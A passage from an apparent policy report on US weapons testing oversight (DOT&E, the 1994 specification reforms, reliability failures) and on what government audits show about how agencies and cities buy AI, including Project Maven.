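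Government staff designed the disputed tests, and the manufacturer did not choose them. The Army laboratory was already independent of the manufacturer, so requiring that independence would have changed nothing.

### What Congress required

Developmental testing compares a system with its specifications. In operational testing, typical military users operate the system under realistic conditions, as the Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) explains. A weapon can pass the first and fail the second if its specifications were wrong. Operational testers judge whether the weapon is effective in combat and whether it is operationally suitable, meaning reliable, maintainable and supportable enough for field use.

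Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in September 1983, after a 91–5 Senate vote. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), there was concern that the military services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, traces the law to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Only the gun's early failures can have influenced the vote, because the decisive tests came later.

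The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* preserves the original terms of the 1983 law in its notes. The president appoints the director, a civilian, without regard to party, and the Senate confirms the appointment. Under the 1983 law, nobody could begin operational testing of a major weapon until the director had approved the test plan and its funding in writing. The Pentagon could not move beyond low-rate production, the small first batches, until the director had reported on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon was effective and suitable. Congress had to receive the same text as the Secretary of Defense, so no official could soften it first.

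The director cannot veto a weapon, and the military services still carry out the tests. The office has influence because it approves the test plans, checks that the services did what they had promised, and reports the results, as POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* describes.

After the Bradley dispute, Congress added a live-fire requirement in 1986. Before a vehicle or aircraft that carries people into combat enters full production, testers must load one with the fuel and explosives it would normally carry and fire at it with the weapons it is likely to face. They must give priority to potential casualties among its users. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

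In 1989 Congress rewrote the production rule. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* still bars a major weapon from full production until initial operational testing is complete. The same law keeps the contractor's employees out of that testing, except in jobs they would also do in combat. It also prevents the Pentagon from relying only on computer simulations or programme documents.

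The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which established the preference for commercial products, also strengthened the test office. It put live-fire testing under the office's director and let the director speak to the Secretary without anyone else's approval. Congress evidently thought buying commercial products was compatible with testing them independently, although the Pentagon was dropping many of its own specifications that year.

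The armed services had the authority to do all of this themselves, but their programme offices had little reason to. A programme manager succeeds by getting a weapon into production on time, and a bad test result can cost the service money it may never get back. Members of Congress had mixed motives too, since weapons factories employ their voters. But they did not have to defend the Army's earlier decisions, and they could not control spending if the only people reporting on a weapon were those who wanted it.

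### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to give up every function the law did not require. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he argued that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons and promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

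Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. On either count, the office lost about half its posts or more. Hegseth's reorganisation also eliminated two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies.

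The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 a year later. In the several years before that drop, the number had never fallen below 237. Some of the drop was harmless, because the Pentagon had finished testing certain programmes and had cancelled or merged others. More worryingly, the remaining staff told GAO's auditors that they had taken on extra programmes, some in fields they did not know, and named electronic warfare as a gap. They also lost access for about two months to the central store of test data, which an outside research institute managed.

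GAO's auditors concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They did not identify a weapon that had done so, and they also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

Hegseth defended the wider policy in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." People can also die because a weapon arrives late, so a slow test is not automatically the safe choice. A January 2026 memo extended the preference for speed to AI. But *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) found little evidence that testing causes the long delays in buying weapons, and noted that former acquisition officials had traced many of those delays to too little testing. Military Times reports that the test office oversaw only about 15 of some 110 projects on the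 Pentagon's "middle tier" route for fielding weapons quickly. Staff at the office warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid legally required tests.

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act of December 18, 2025, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. Until September 30, 2027, the Secretary must also send Congress a plan and wait 30 days before reducing any of seven testing programmes, one of which assesses cyber defences. Congress separately asked the office to report, within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, on the effects of the reorganisation, but had not received the report by May 2026.

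The dispute then spread to the test results. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) from Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Terrill, 2026). They argued that Congress had always intended the reports to be public. The provision they quoted requires the director to give Congress a version free of restrictions on sharing, but it does not mention a website. Congress can still get the evidence under that provision, but outside experts who might have spotted an error in it cannot.

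The next defence bill may change the office again. POGO (2026) reported in September that the House had passed its version on July 22, 2026, by 216 votes to 212, but that the Senate had failed to bring its own to the floor. Negotiations between the chambers were approaching. The House bill has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to BillSponsor. Hegseth had abolished the deputies' senior rank, which gave them a standing close to that of a two-star general.

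### New rules on tests and prices

The December 2025 act also set up alternative test pathways that give developmental and operational testing a single set of objectives, according to Morgan Lewis' *Defense Funding and Policies Set for Next Year* (2025). Toh and Gledhill had criticised an earlier Senate version because they thought it relied heavily on companies to test their own products and made it harder to tell a fixable flaw from an unworkable idea.

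The reformers have a good argument about software, which changes too often for one long test at the end. The Defense Science Board recommended continuous testing in 2024, and GAO urged the Pentagon in December 2025 to involve testers early and test repeatedly. Neither recommendation requires testers to give up their independence. Combining the two kinds of test saves duplicate work if independent testers help write the objectives and can see the raw data. If they arrive later and receive only the company's summary, combining the tests removes the check that Congress created.

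Congress also relaxed the rules on price disclosure. A 1962 law requires companies to give the Pentagon certified cost data for many contracts without real price competition. The threshold for this requirement rose from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). Haynes Boone reports that Congress also exempted "nontraditional" contractors, broadly those without recent contracts under the full federal cost accounting standards. Supporters say the old rules were unrealistic for companies whose main costs are intangible, such as software development. Toh and Gledhill answer that companies track these costs anyway and can charge the government for certifying them.

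Cost data help an official judge whether a vendor that refuses a safety evaluation can't afford it or just wants a higher price. The higher threshold for requiring these data probably changes little for frontier AI, because commercial products were already exempt at any price. The Army's licences for Maven, Palantir's AI system for analysing images and sensor data, count as commercial.

### What carries over to AI

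The C-5A, the Sergeant York and the Bradley were all agency-directed purchases. The military knew what it wanted and was the main or only customer, yet it still had poor evidence about quality. This counts against the idea that supply-led buying is the main reason safety evidence is missing, and supports the rival explanation that the buyer did not want the evidence badly enough. But the buyer included people and institutions with different priorities. Weinberger overruled the Army, and Congress imposed tests that the services had not chosen. A government may therefore want safety evidence even when the office signing the contract does not.

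An AI project office can have the same incentives as the Army's programme offices, especially if its leaders have promised quick adoption. Toh and Gledhill describe an Army contract with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for augmented-reality headsets. The Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined a minimum level of soldier acceptance for the headset. Without that minimum, no result could count as a failure. Civilian agencies face a milder version of the problem. The General Services Administration tests the models on USAi independently of the vendors, but it also runs the platform and has an interest in its success.

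Independence from the vendor matters more for AI than it did for the Bradley. The Army owned the vehicle and could shoot at it, but an AI vendor usually controls access to its model. An independent office would have little to report if it lacked that access or wasn't told when the model changed. Once testers have access, independence from the project office matters just as much, because they still have to choose difficult cases and publish bad results.

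The legal check on weapons is also hard to copy directly for AI. It works because the Pentagon buys a few tanks or aircraft before it buys hundreds, so testers can try them while most of the money is still unspent. A commercial chatbot has no small first batch, and an agency can give it to every employee on the first day. The nearest equivalent would be a rule against expanding a pilot project until independent testers had reported. A $200 million AI agreement also falls below the spending threshold above which the test office must oversee weapons programmes, although the director can choose to add smaller programmes.

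Even so, independence from the project office is easier to obtain in one respect. An agency needs the vendor's agreement for access and notice, but it doesn't need agreement from anyone outside government to take the test plan away from the officials who want the purchase to succeed.

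## What happened when the Pentagon dropped its own specifications?

By the end of the 1980s an independent office oversaw the final tests of major weapons, but the military services and their contractors still wrote the specifications, chose the parts and tested the prototypes. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon moved much of this earlier work towards the contractors, cancelled many of its own technical standards and told officials to prefer commercial products, much as the 2025 orders do. A decade later, about half of new weapons were failing their operational tests. Some Pentagon officials blamed the reform, but several other things had changed in the same years.

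### Two kinds of specification

GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) illustrates the old system with an electrical circuit. A military specification might describe the kind of wire to use, while a military standard might describe how to fasten the wire and which tests to run on the circuit. Officials call both "milspecs". A performance specification states the result a product must achieve and how the buyer will check it, but leaves the method to the supplier. For the same circuit, it might state how much current the circuit must carry, how much heat and vibration the circuit must survive, and the shape of the plug.

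The Pentagon had about 30,000 military specifications, or milspecs, in the early 1990s, according to *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?* (McNally, 1998). McNally, an Air Force contracting officer, traces them to failures in the field. In 1942, for example, a German tank unit on its way to Stalingrad could move only 42 of its 104 tanks because mice had eaten the insulation off the wiring. A rule that insulation must be rodent-proof guards against a problem that a new supplier might not think of. Specifying a detailed design also lets soldiers repair every tank of one type with the same spare part.

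But officials also wrote milspecs for dog combs and fruitcakes. One manufacturer set up a separate assembly line for military white gloves and charged $32 a pair, though it sold nearly identical gloves to the public for $20. Milspecs also referred to other milspecs, so a contract could bind a company to requirements that nobody had chosen for that product. Some milspecs were also wrong. *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Fries, Cherry and colleagues, 2015) describes a military handbook for predicting the reliability of electronic parts as discredited because its predictions were invalid and inaccurate.

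The theory of incomplete contracts supports performance specifications, provided officials put the right figure in the contract and test for it. McNally warned that performance specifications might need more testing than milspecs and let the contractor choose the test procedure.

### The 1994 reforms

Defense Secretary William Perry changed the order of preference on June 29, 1994, with *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994), known as the Perry memo. Officials buying a new system or upgrading an old one had to use a performance specification or, if that was impractical, a standard from outside government, such as one written by an industry association. They could use a milspec only as a last resort, with a waiver from the senior official who decided whether the programme could proceed. The memo made an exception for the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, whose head would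 go on choosing the specifications for its reactors under an existing law.

Perry also ordered the services to reduce direct oversight by replacing some testing and inspection, during both development and production, with outside standards and process controls, which are checks on how a factory works. This part of the memo probably mattered more for safety than the change in specifications, because a buyer that no longer prescribes how a product is made relies mainly on tests to learn whether it is any good.

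The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, passed the same year, created the preference for commercial products. McNally explains that it also widened the legal definition of a commercial product and removed some administrative requirements, including the requirement to provide detailed cost and pricing data. An official who bought a commercial product would therefore know less about both how the company had made it and what it had cost to make.

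The reformers' case was strong, especially for electronics. Perry reported that companies designed a new generation of commercial technology in three to four years, while the Pentagon took eight to ten. Many military systems were obsolete by the time troops received them. Motorola had two plants in Phoenix, a world-class one for commercial customers and an obsolete one for defence work. In the 1991 Gulf War, many commercial components performed as well as their military counterparts or better, at a much lower price. The Pentagon's procurement spending had also fallen by 70% since 1985, which left it less able to support its own electronics industry. Governments are in much the same position with frontier AI.

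The promised savings were less certain. GAO noted that the Pentagon team behind the reform had made 24 recommendations but estimated the dollar benefits of only two. Perry expected billions of dollars in savings, including about $700 million from electronics, but his officials had no reliable data to support either figure. McNally later reported more than $2 billion in savings and avoided costs, but called the evidence anecdotal and partly credited other reforms.

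### How a preference became a ban

Reformers had tried for twenty years to reduce the use of milspecs, with little success, so Perry's staff set out to change the habits of the whole workforce. McNally thought they had gone too far. Army programme managers followed an unwritten rule that a programme with milspecs would not win approval. Some copied the text of a milspec into the contract without its label, or listed it "for guidance only", which left companies unsure what the Army required. In the Air Force, the number of specifications and standards fell from 110 to 43 for the Milstar communications satellite, and from 200 to five for the scheduled overhaul of C-130 transport aircraft.

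The Aerospace Industries Association complained that the Pentagon was cancelling documents that reflected the best commercial practice, and that industry would have to write replacements. McNally mentions particular concern about documents that defined up to a third of the parts on most aircraft. Here the buyer was giving up requirements that its suppliers wanted to keep, which fits the rival explanation better than one based on vendors' power.

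McNally reports that some sellers of commercial hardware blocked the release of test results by threatening to sue. One government organisation had tested a type of power converter and planned to publish the findings on the web, but was deterred. Each buyer then had to repeat the tests or trust the seller. McNally's article is an opinion piece and takes this account from the trade press, so it doesn't show how common such threats were.

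### Reliability growth

The services also largely gave up reliability growth, in which engineers test a system from the start of development, find out why it fails, fix the causes and test again. Engineers usually measure progress by the mean time between failures, which is hours of operation divided by the number of failures.

Suppose the Army tests a prototype radio for 1,000 hours and it fails 40 times, so its mean time between failures is 25 hours. Engineers trace 14 of the failures to a loose connector, 10 to a cooling fan and 6 to a software crash, while the other 10 each have a different cause. They fix the three common faults one at a time. Assume that each fix works completely and that failures occur at random at a steady rate. The chance of getting through t hours without a failure is then e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures, and the radio improves as follows.

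| Version | Failures in 1,000 hours | Mean time between failures | Chance of 24 hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 40 | 25 hours | 38% |
| New connector | 26 | 38 hours | 54% |
| New fan | 16 | 63 hours | 68% |
| Software fixed | 10 | 100 hours | 79% |

Further progress would be slower, because each of the remaining failures needs its own repair. Suppose instead that the contract only requires 100 hours between failures, and the Army checks this once, at the end of development. By the time it discovers that the radio runs just 25 hours between failures, the design is finished and most of the money is gone. The Army can then delay the radio for a redesign or accept it as it is.

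The Pentagon adopted reliability growth partly because industry had recommended it in the early 1970s, according to the Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008). The board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that programmes using the method between 1980 and 1988 had, on average, quadrupled their mean time between failures. It named the Abrams tank, the Patriot missile and the Black Hawk helicopter among the successes. In the mid-to-late 1990s the services stopped using the method in most programmes other than those for Navy and Air Force aircraft. Instead, they relied on a single test at the end to check whether a system met the required figure, an approach that 35 years of experience had shown to be ineffective on its own.

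This usually cost more than it saved. The board cited estimates that operating and supporting a weapon accounts for at least two-thirds of its lifetime cost, and that spending twice the price of one unit on reliability could cut support costs by about 35%. But a programme manager pays for development tests out of the programme's budget, while someone else pays for spare parts years later.

Some contracts omitted even the final figure. The board described a major multi-service programme whose first contract contained no suitability requirements. Its software crashed so often during operational testing that the testers gave up. A performance specification that leaves out reliability protects the buyer less than the old milspecs, which at least prescribed sound engineering practices.

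### How many weapons failed?

The Pentagon's acquisition chief set up the board's study in 2007 to find out why so many weapons were failing initial operational testing. The board examined results for all the services from 2001 to 2006, Army reliability results starting in 1997, and Navy results starting in 1999. It reported a "dramatic increase" in unsuitable systems. All of these results date from after the Perry memo, so they cannot show how often weapons failed before the reform.

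In a longer count, Lo, Balaban and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, found that testers had judged 36 of 136 systems unsuitable between 1984 and 2006. Fries and colleagues, a panel of the National Research Council, checked only whether each system in a later group had met its reliability requirement.

| Period | What the count covers | What counts as failure | Share that failed |
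|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2006 | 136 systems | Unsuitable | 26% |
| 1999–2007 | 264 Navy operational tests | Unsuitable | 33% |
| 2000 to about 2007 | Programmes that completed initial operational testing | Ineffective, unsuitable or both | About 50% |
| 2006–2011 | 52 major systems | Missed the reliability requirement | 50% |

The full count, in which 36 of 136 systems were unsuitable, allows a rough estimate of the failure rate before 2000. If 40 of the systems were tested from 2000 onwards and half of those were unsuitable, then 16 of the 96 earlier systems were unsuitable, or 17%. On these assumptions, the failure rate tripled.

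But the 50% figure includes weapons that were reliable enough and failed because they were ineffective in combat. The board is inconsistent about this, and in one passage applies the figure to unsuitable systems alone. If the true rate for unsuitable systems alone was closer to the Navy's 33%, about 13 of the 40 would have failed, leaving 23 among the 96 earlier systems, or 24%. A rise from 24% to 33% could easily be chance in groups this small. These numbers make some deterioration likely, but it could be anything from slight to severe.

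### The SBIRS satellites

In some programmes the Pentagon went further and gave the contractor responsibility for the whole system, under a policy called Total System Performance Responsibility. In the Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), a joint panel of Pentagon and Air Force advisers reviewed the policy's results for satellites. The panel wrote that government managers had exchanged "oversight" for "insight". They could watch the contractor's work but had much less authority to direct it.

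The panel's worst example was SBIRS High, a group of satellites and sensors that detect missile launches by their heat. The Air Force began the programme in 1996 with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. The winning bid was $1.6 billion, although the most probable cost was $2.4 billion. Officials let the contractor manage requirements, which the panel considered a job that only government should do. A separate report in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* series also found that the programme office had not controlled changes to requirements and had left many of those decisions to contractors or its own junior managers.

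By late 2001 the Pentagon expected an overrun of more than $2 billion. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003) reports that an independent team found the programme had started with overly optimistic assumptions about software reuse and the benefits of commercial practices. The Air Force restructured the programme in August 2002. It tightened its own oversight, tied the contractor's fees to the delivery of working capabilities, and raised the contract's value to $4.4 billion. It also delayed the first launch of a complete satellite from 2004 to 2006.

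More oversight could not quickly undo the early decisions. The programme had passed its main design review a year before the restructuring with half of its drawings finished, although GAO recommends finishing 90%. Engineers later made 39 changes to the first sensor to stop electromagnetic interference that threatened the satellite carrying it. A test in May 2003 exposed flaws in the software meant to keep the sensor watching the earth and tracking missiles.

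SBIRS High is the clearest case of harm from giving up control, but it had other problems. The technology was hard, and in 1998 the Air Force delayed the satellites by two years to pay for other things, which forced the contractor to stop and restart work. The 2003 panel named the loss of government control as one of five basic causes of trouble in space programmes. The others included unrealistic cost estimates and growing requirements.

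The contract also gave Lockheed Martin limited reason to be careful. Until 2002, the government repaid the company's costs and added a fee that depended on its assessment of the company's work. Lockheed Martin was therefore responsible for the system's performance but didn't bear most of the cost of failure. For the C-5A, Lockheed had at least promised a price and a level of performance.

The panel also found that government and contractor staff had sometimes noticed problems on space programmes but not reported them to senior officials. They usually said they thought they had been told not to, or that nobody in government wanted to know. Stronger contract terms would have done little to help a buyer that discouraged people from reporting problems.

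### Did the reform cause the failures?

Several problems do trace back to the reform. The Defense Science Board found in 2008 that some late-1990s contracts lacked clauses giving the government access to the contractor's test data. Officials also chose commercial parts to save money without checking whether the parts could withstand the heat and vibration of military use. Fitting a commercial product into a weapon often took as much design and testing as a new part, and the mismatch delayed some programmes and ended others. A chatbot that works well for office staff may similarly need thorough testing before a benefits agency uses it on claims.

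The board was less sure that the reform had ended reliability growth. It suggested that the services might have stopped it because they had lost experienced staff and wanted to save money in the short term. It also thought it "probable" that many of the problems would have occurred without most of the reforms. A few months later, a Pentagon official listed the way the Pentagon had carried out the reform as a cause of poor reliability, without mentioning the board's doubts, in the conference slides *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008).

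Staff cuts are the most serious rival explanation. The Pentagon's acquisition workforce had already shrunk by 134,000 jobs, or 23%, between 1988 and 1994, according to GAO. Congress ordered further cuts from 1996 to 1999. The Army cut the soldiers assigned to developmental testing from 1,836 to 61. At one buying centre, the number of reliability engineers fell from 50 in 1997 to 5 in 2007. These staff wrote reliability requirements and checked whether contractors were meeting them.

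The cuts are hard to separate from the reform because Perry's officials expected contractors to do more of the checking, which made government testers look less necessary. Charles Adolph, who led the 2008 study, told senators that many offices had cut far more than Congress required, in some cases by 60% (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Acquisition of Major Weapons Systems by the Department of Defense*, 2009). One member of his task force had said that the government went from overseeing the work to having insight into it, and then to not seeing it at all.

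Comparing the services suggests that keeping the tests was not enough when nobody acted on the results. The Navy cut its developmental test staff by only 10% and kept government testers directly involved, yet it judged about a third of its systems unsuitable. Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programmes also kept reliability growth testing, but many of their aircraft still failed on reliability or maintenance. The board blamed poor initial requirements, a lack of reliability specialists and a habit of leaving known faults unrepaired.

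Weapons had also become harder to build. They contained far more software and had to work with many other systems, and either change could raise the failure rate under any procurement policy. The timing fits this explanation at least as well. If a weapon took eight to ten years to design, one begun just after Perry's memo would have reached its final tests between 2002 and 2004. Many of the weapons that failed in 2000 and 2001 must have begun under the old rules, although Perry's changes also reached existing contracts.

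Testers' standards may also have changed. The board acknowledged that judging a weapon "suitable" involves some subjectivity, so stricter testers could raise the failure rate without any change in the weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, the services were also in a hurry to equip troops. Officials usually knew about major reliability problems before operational testing began but rarely delayed the test to fix them, so some weapons failed because the services had sent them for testing too early.

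The reform probably made reliability worse by removing standards and access to data at a time when the people who could have made up for the loss were leaving. The evidence is too weak to say how much of the damage the reform caused by itself. The reform is also not a clear example of vendor power, because the Pentagon was the main customer for its weapons and could have kept reliability growth as a condition of every contract, but chose not to.

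### The corrections of 2008 and 2009

The Pentagon changed course before the board published its report. A working group began drafting new reliability rules in February 2008. In July the acquisition chief ordered every programme to have a reliability plan that included a growth programme, according to DiPetto. Industry and government also wrote a new reliability standard that officials could cite in contracts. It replaced some of the guidance lost in the 1990s without bringing back the old milspecs.

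Senators Carl Levin and John McCain then introduced the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, which became law in May 2009. They proposed restoring the post of director of developmental testing, whose office the Pentagon had dismantled in 1999, and rebuilding the government's engineering staff. They also proposed appointing an independent director of cost assessment, using more prototypes, and cancelling failing programmes that nobody could justify after a full review. Levin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country was suffering the consequences of not doing engineering work and developmental testing early enough.

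The first results looked good. In its fiscal year 2008 report, DOT&E judged two of eight systems (25%) unsuitable, down from 50% the year before. The director warned that it would be some time before anyone could be sure of a trend. The warning was justified, because even if half of all systems were still unsuitable, a group of eight would have two or fewer failures by chance about one year in seven.

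Half of the 52 systems that Fries and colleagues examined from 2006 to 2011 missed their reliability requirements. Engineers had designed most of those systems before 2008, so the results are not a fair test of the corrections. The panel supported the new rules but reported in 2015 that the Pentagon had not fully absorbed them and was applying them inconsistently.

All 52 systems went into full production, including those that had missed their requirements. Fries and colleagues explain this partly by who bears the risk. A commercial manufacturer that sells an unreliable product pays for repairs under warranty and loses later sales, so it has reason to design for reliability from the start. The Pentagon commits itself to buying large numbers of a weapon before its defects are apparent, and then bears most of the cost of those defects. The reformers of 1994 had wanted contractors to work as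 they did for commercial customers, but the Pentagon cannot stop buying as easily as those customers usually can.

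## What do audits of government AI purchases show?

The main evidence on federal AI purchases is GAO's April 2026 audit. Officials at all the agencies it examined said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. Officials who buy AI have few specifications to start from, whereas the Pentagon had about 30,000 to cut back when it changed its buying rules in 1994. Researchers have also interviewed officials in seven US cities, and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside individual departments, reported in 2026 on AI at Veterans Affairs and Agriculture. These studies contain many examples of missing safety terms, fewer examples of vendors refusing them, and hardly any measurement of harm.

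### How GAO chose its cases

GAO's auditors examined 13 AI purchases in depth: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies had signed for those purchases between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. They also spoke to officials at the Department of Commerce, mostly about government-wide work such as methods for evaluating AI.

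For the civilian agencies, the auditors searched news reports and public lists of AI uses. The Pentagon doesn't have to publish such a list, so the auditors used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They then chose 13 purchases that differed in type of AI, form of contract, stage of purchase and effect on citizens. These include facial matching at airports, software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, and a targeting system for an Army combat vehicle.

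Auditors who choose purchases for variety can find different kinds of problems, but they cannot tell from that sample how common each one is. If five of the 13 purchases had lacked a testing clause, GAO could not have concluded that about 40% of federal AI purchases lack one. GAO therefore calls the sample nongeneralizable. It also picked Defense and Homeland Security partly because their AI purchasing was relatively mature, so they are not typical agencies.

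GAO also doesn't report how many of the 13 purchases were vendor-driven or how many contracts lacked safety terms, so the audit cannot show whether vendor-driven purchases have weaker terms than agency-directed ones. All 44 contracts and agreements predate OMB's April 2025 guidance on buying AI, so they can't be used to evaluate that guidance.

### Contracts with no room for AI terms

The chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software is the audit's clearest example of a vendor-driven purchase. GSA had no written requirement for judging the chatbot's answers. But GAO warns about costs and model drift in such purchases generally, not in this one specifically. The auditors do not report that the chatbot failed or describe the terms that covered it, and a wrong answer about a broken boiler is unlikely to hurt anyone.

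GAO's other vendor-driven example is medical software with AI features, which VA ordered through a GSA catalogue. The software is probably Persyst, which helps clinicians detect seizures and is the only item on GAO's list that fits the description. An error in it could matter much more than one in the first example, but GAO reports no failure in either case.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had more control over what it bought. But it had ordered its disaster-planning tool through an existing contract to save time, so it could not require the vendor to run the post-award tests it wanted for improving the tool's features.

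GAO does not suggest that the vendor refused to do the tests, and FEMA might have got them by paying more under a new contract. FEMA had stopped using the tool by February 2026, but GAO doesn't say why, so this is not evidence that the missing tests caused a problem.

In another purchase, FEMA used AI to assess damage to buildings from aerial photographs. Here too, GAO describes officials failing to secure a right before awarding the contract, when they had the most bargaining power. The agency lacked certain data rights at the award, so officials could not share the results with other federal and state bodies, although they thought such sharing would be key to disaster recovery.

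### Project Maven

Project Maven shows how contract terms can change over several rounds of buying. The Pentagon set up the project in April 2017 to bring AI into military use quickly, starting with the analysis of drone video. Google was an early supplier. According to The Intercept (2019), Google told employees that the project was worth "only" $9 million, but leaks showed that executives thought it could bring in $250 million a year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract. In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire, which shows that a vendor can give up military work even when it expects the business to grow.

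The Pentagon then spread the work among other suppliers. Between September 2018 and February 2020, it awarded three contracts to ECS Federal and one to MORSE Corporation, and signed a research agreement with a group of universities led by Carnegie Mellon, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). The inspector general found that officials had monitored all five agreements successfully and followed the rules, using measures of progress that the Maven team had developed. But the team had not written down its monitoring procedures, so they could easily have been lost when staff left. The team documented them before the inspector general published the report.

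Officials gave GAO a less favourable account. They said the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They learned that without clear requirements in the contracts, they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries the project depended on. Both accounts can be true, because an inspector who checks whether officials enforced a contract may find nothing wrong even if the contract left out most of what they needed to enforce.

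Maven's officials have since added performance requirements and ways to measure them before awarding follow-on contracts. They also gave relatively small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. Officials still wanted more training on intellectual property after a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers. GAO mentions no vendor that refused the new requirements, which suggests that the early contracts were weak mainly because officials had not asked for more. The audit does not compare the performance of systems bought before and after the change.

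Palantir became Maven's main industry partner after Google left. Its platform, Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors on a single map, where officers can pick targets and order strikes. In the opinion piece *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) object that Palantir owns this platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. In terms of the contract theory discussed earlier, Palantir holds many of the residual control rights.

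The Pentagon's dependence on the platform has grown. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. The Marine Corps bought its own licence that September, according to the service's *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). In January 2026 an Army command ordered up to $3.2 million of the software without competition. The official justification, listed in the contract database HigherGov, is that only one company could supply it.

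In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. Feinberg wrote that this would provide stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Stable funding helps engineers plan, but it also makes any Pentagon threat to leave Palantir less believable.

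Officials told GAO that requirements were missing from Maven's image-analysis work at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and GAO does not name Palantir. From 2022 that agency handled the image-recognition models, while a separate Pentagon office paid for the Palantir licences, so it would be a mistake to blame Palantir's ownership for the missing requirements. Palantir's platform meets the conditions for lock-in, but none of these sources describes Palantir using its position to refuse a safety term.

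### Purchases that escape review

Federal agencies sign contracts for most of the AI that auditors examine, but city employees can often get AI without a contract. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Most worked in technology or innovation departments. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers checked the answers against the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

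The researchers started with contacts in four cities and asked to be introduced to others. They invited eight cities, and seven agreed. The sample covers all four main regions of the country but over-represents large cities. The researchers did not interview vendors, so the study gives only the cities' side of each disagreement.

When cities buy through a formal competition, officials have much the same chances to add safety requirements as federal officials do. But city rules usually let employees buy items below a price limit on a government payment card, without a competition and sometimes without telling the technology department. One procurement director said the limits were meant to direct attention to the riskiest purchases, with cost as the measure of risk.

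Cost is a poor measure of AI risk. One official described an employee who used a free transcription tool without a proper way to get people's consent to collect their data. The tool could have exposed residents' information or confidential city business, which its vendor might use to improve its models. Another city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. Johnson and colleagues also point to New Orleans, where Palantir donated predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". A police department can acquire a system that affects people's liberty without spending enough to trigger a review.

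Cities can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has signed. This saves time, but officials often leave its terms unchanged. New AI clauses in the city's own contract templates then have no effect. The clauses also have no effect when an employee clicks to accept a free tool's standard terms.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal process. Their interviews make this plausible, but they did not count purchases, and nobody can count tools that employees never reported. Cities can still require a review before employees accept a free product from a vendor. One large city sends anything involving a vendor, including donations, through a central review and attaches a contract and a description of the work.

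### How vendors respond to requests

The same interviews contain the best evidence in these studies that vendors resist safety requirements. City officials asked vendors how they had trained and tested their systems, and many vendors declined to answer, saying the information was proprietary. Three officials said vendors refused to give them accuracy figures broken down by group, such as race or sex. Two could not find out whether a vendor would use the city's data to train its models. One city had bought a system for detecting gunshots, but the vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on measuring performance, so officials devised their own measures.

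Some vendors were more helpful. A drone company told one city where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep them out of those places. Information from a vendor can therefore improve safety even if the product stays the same.

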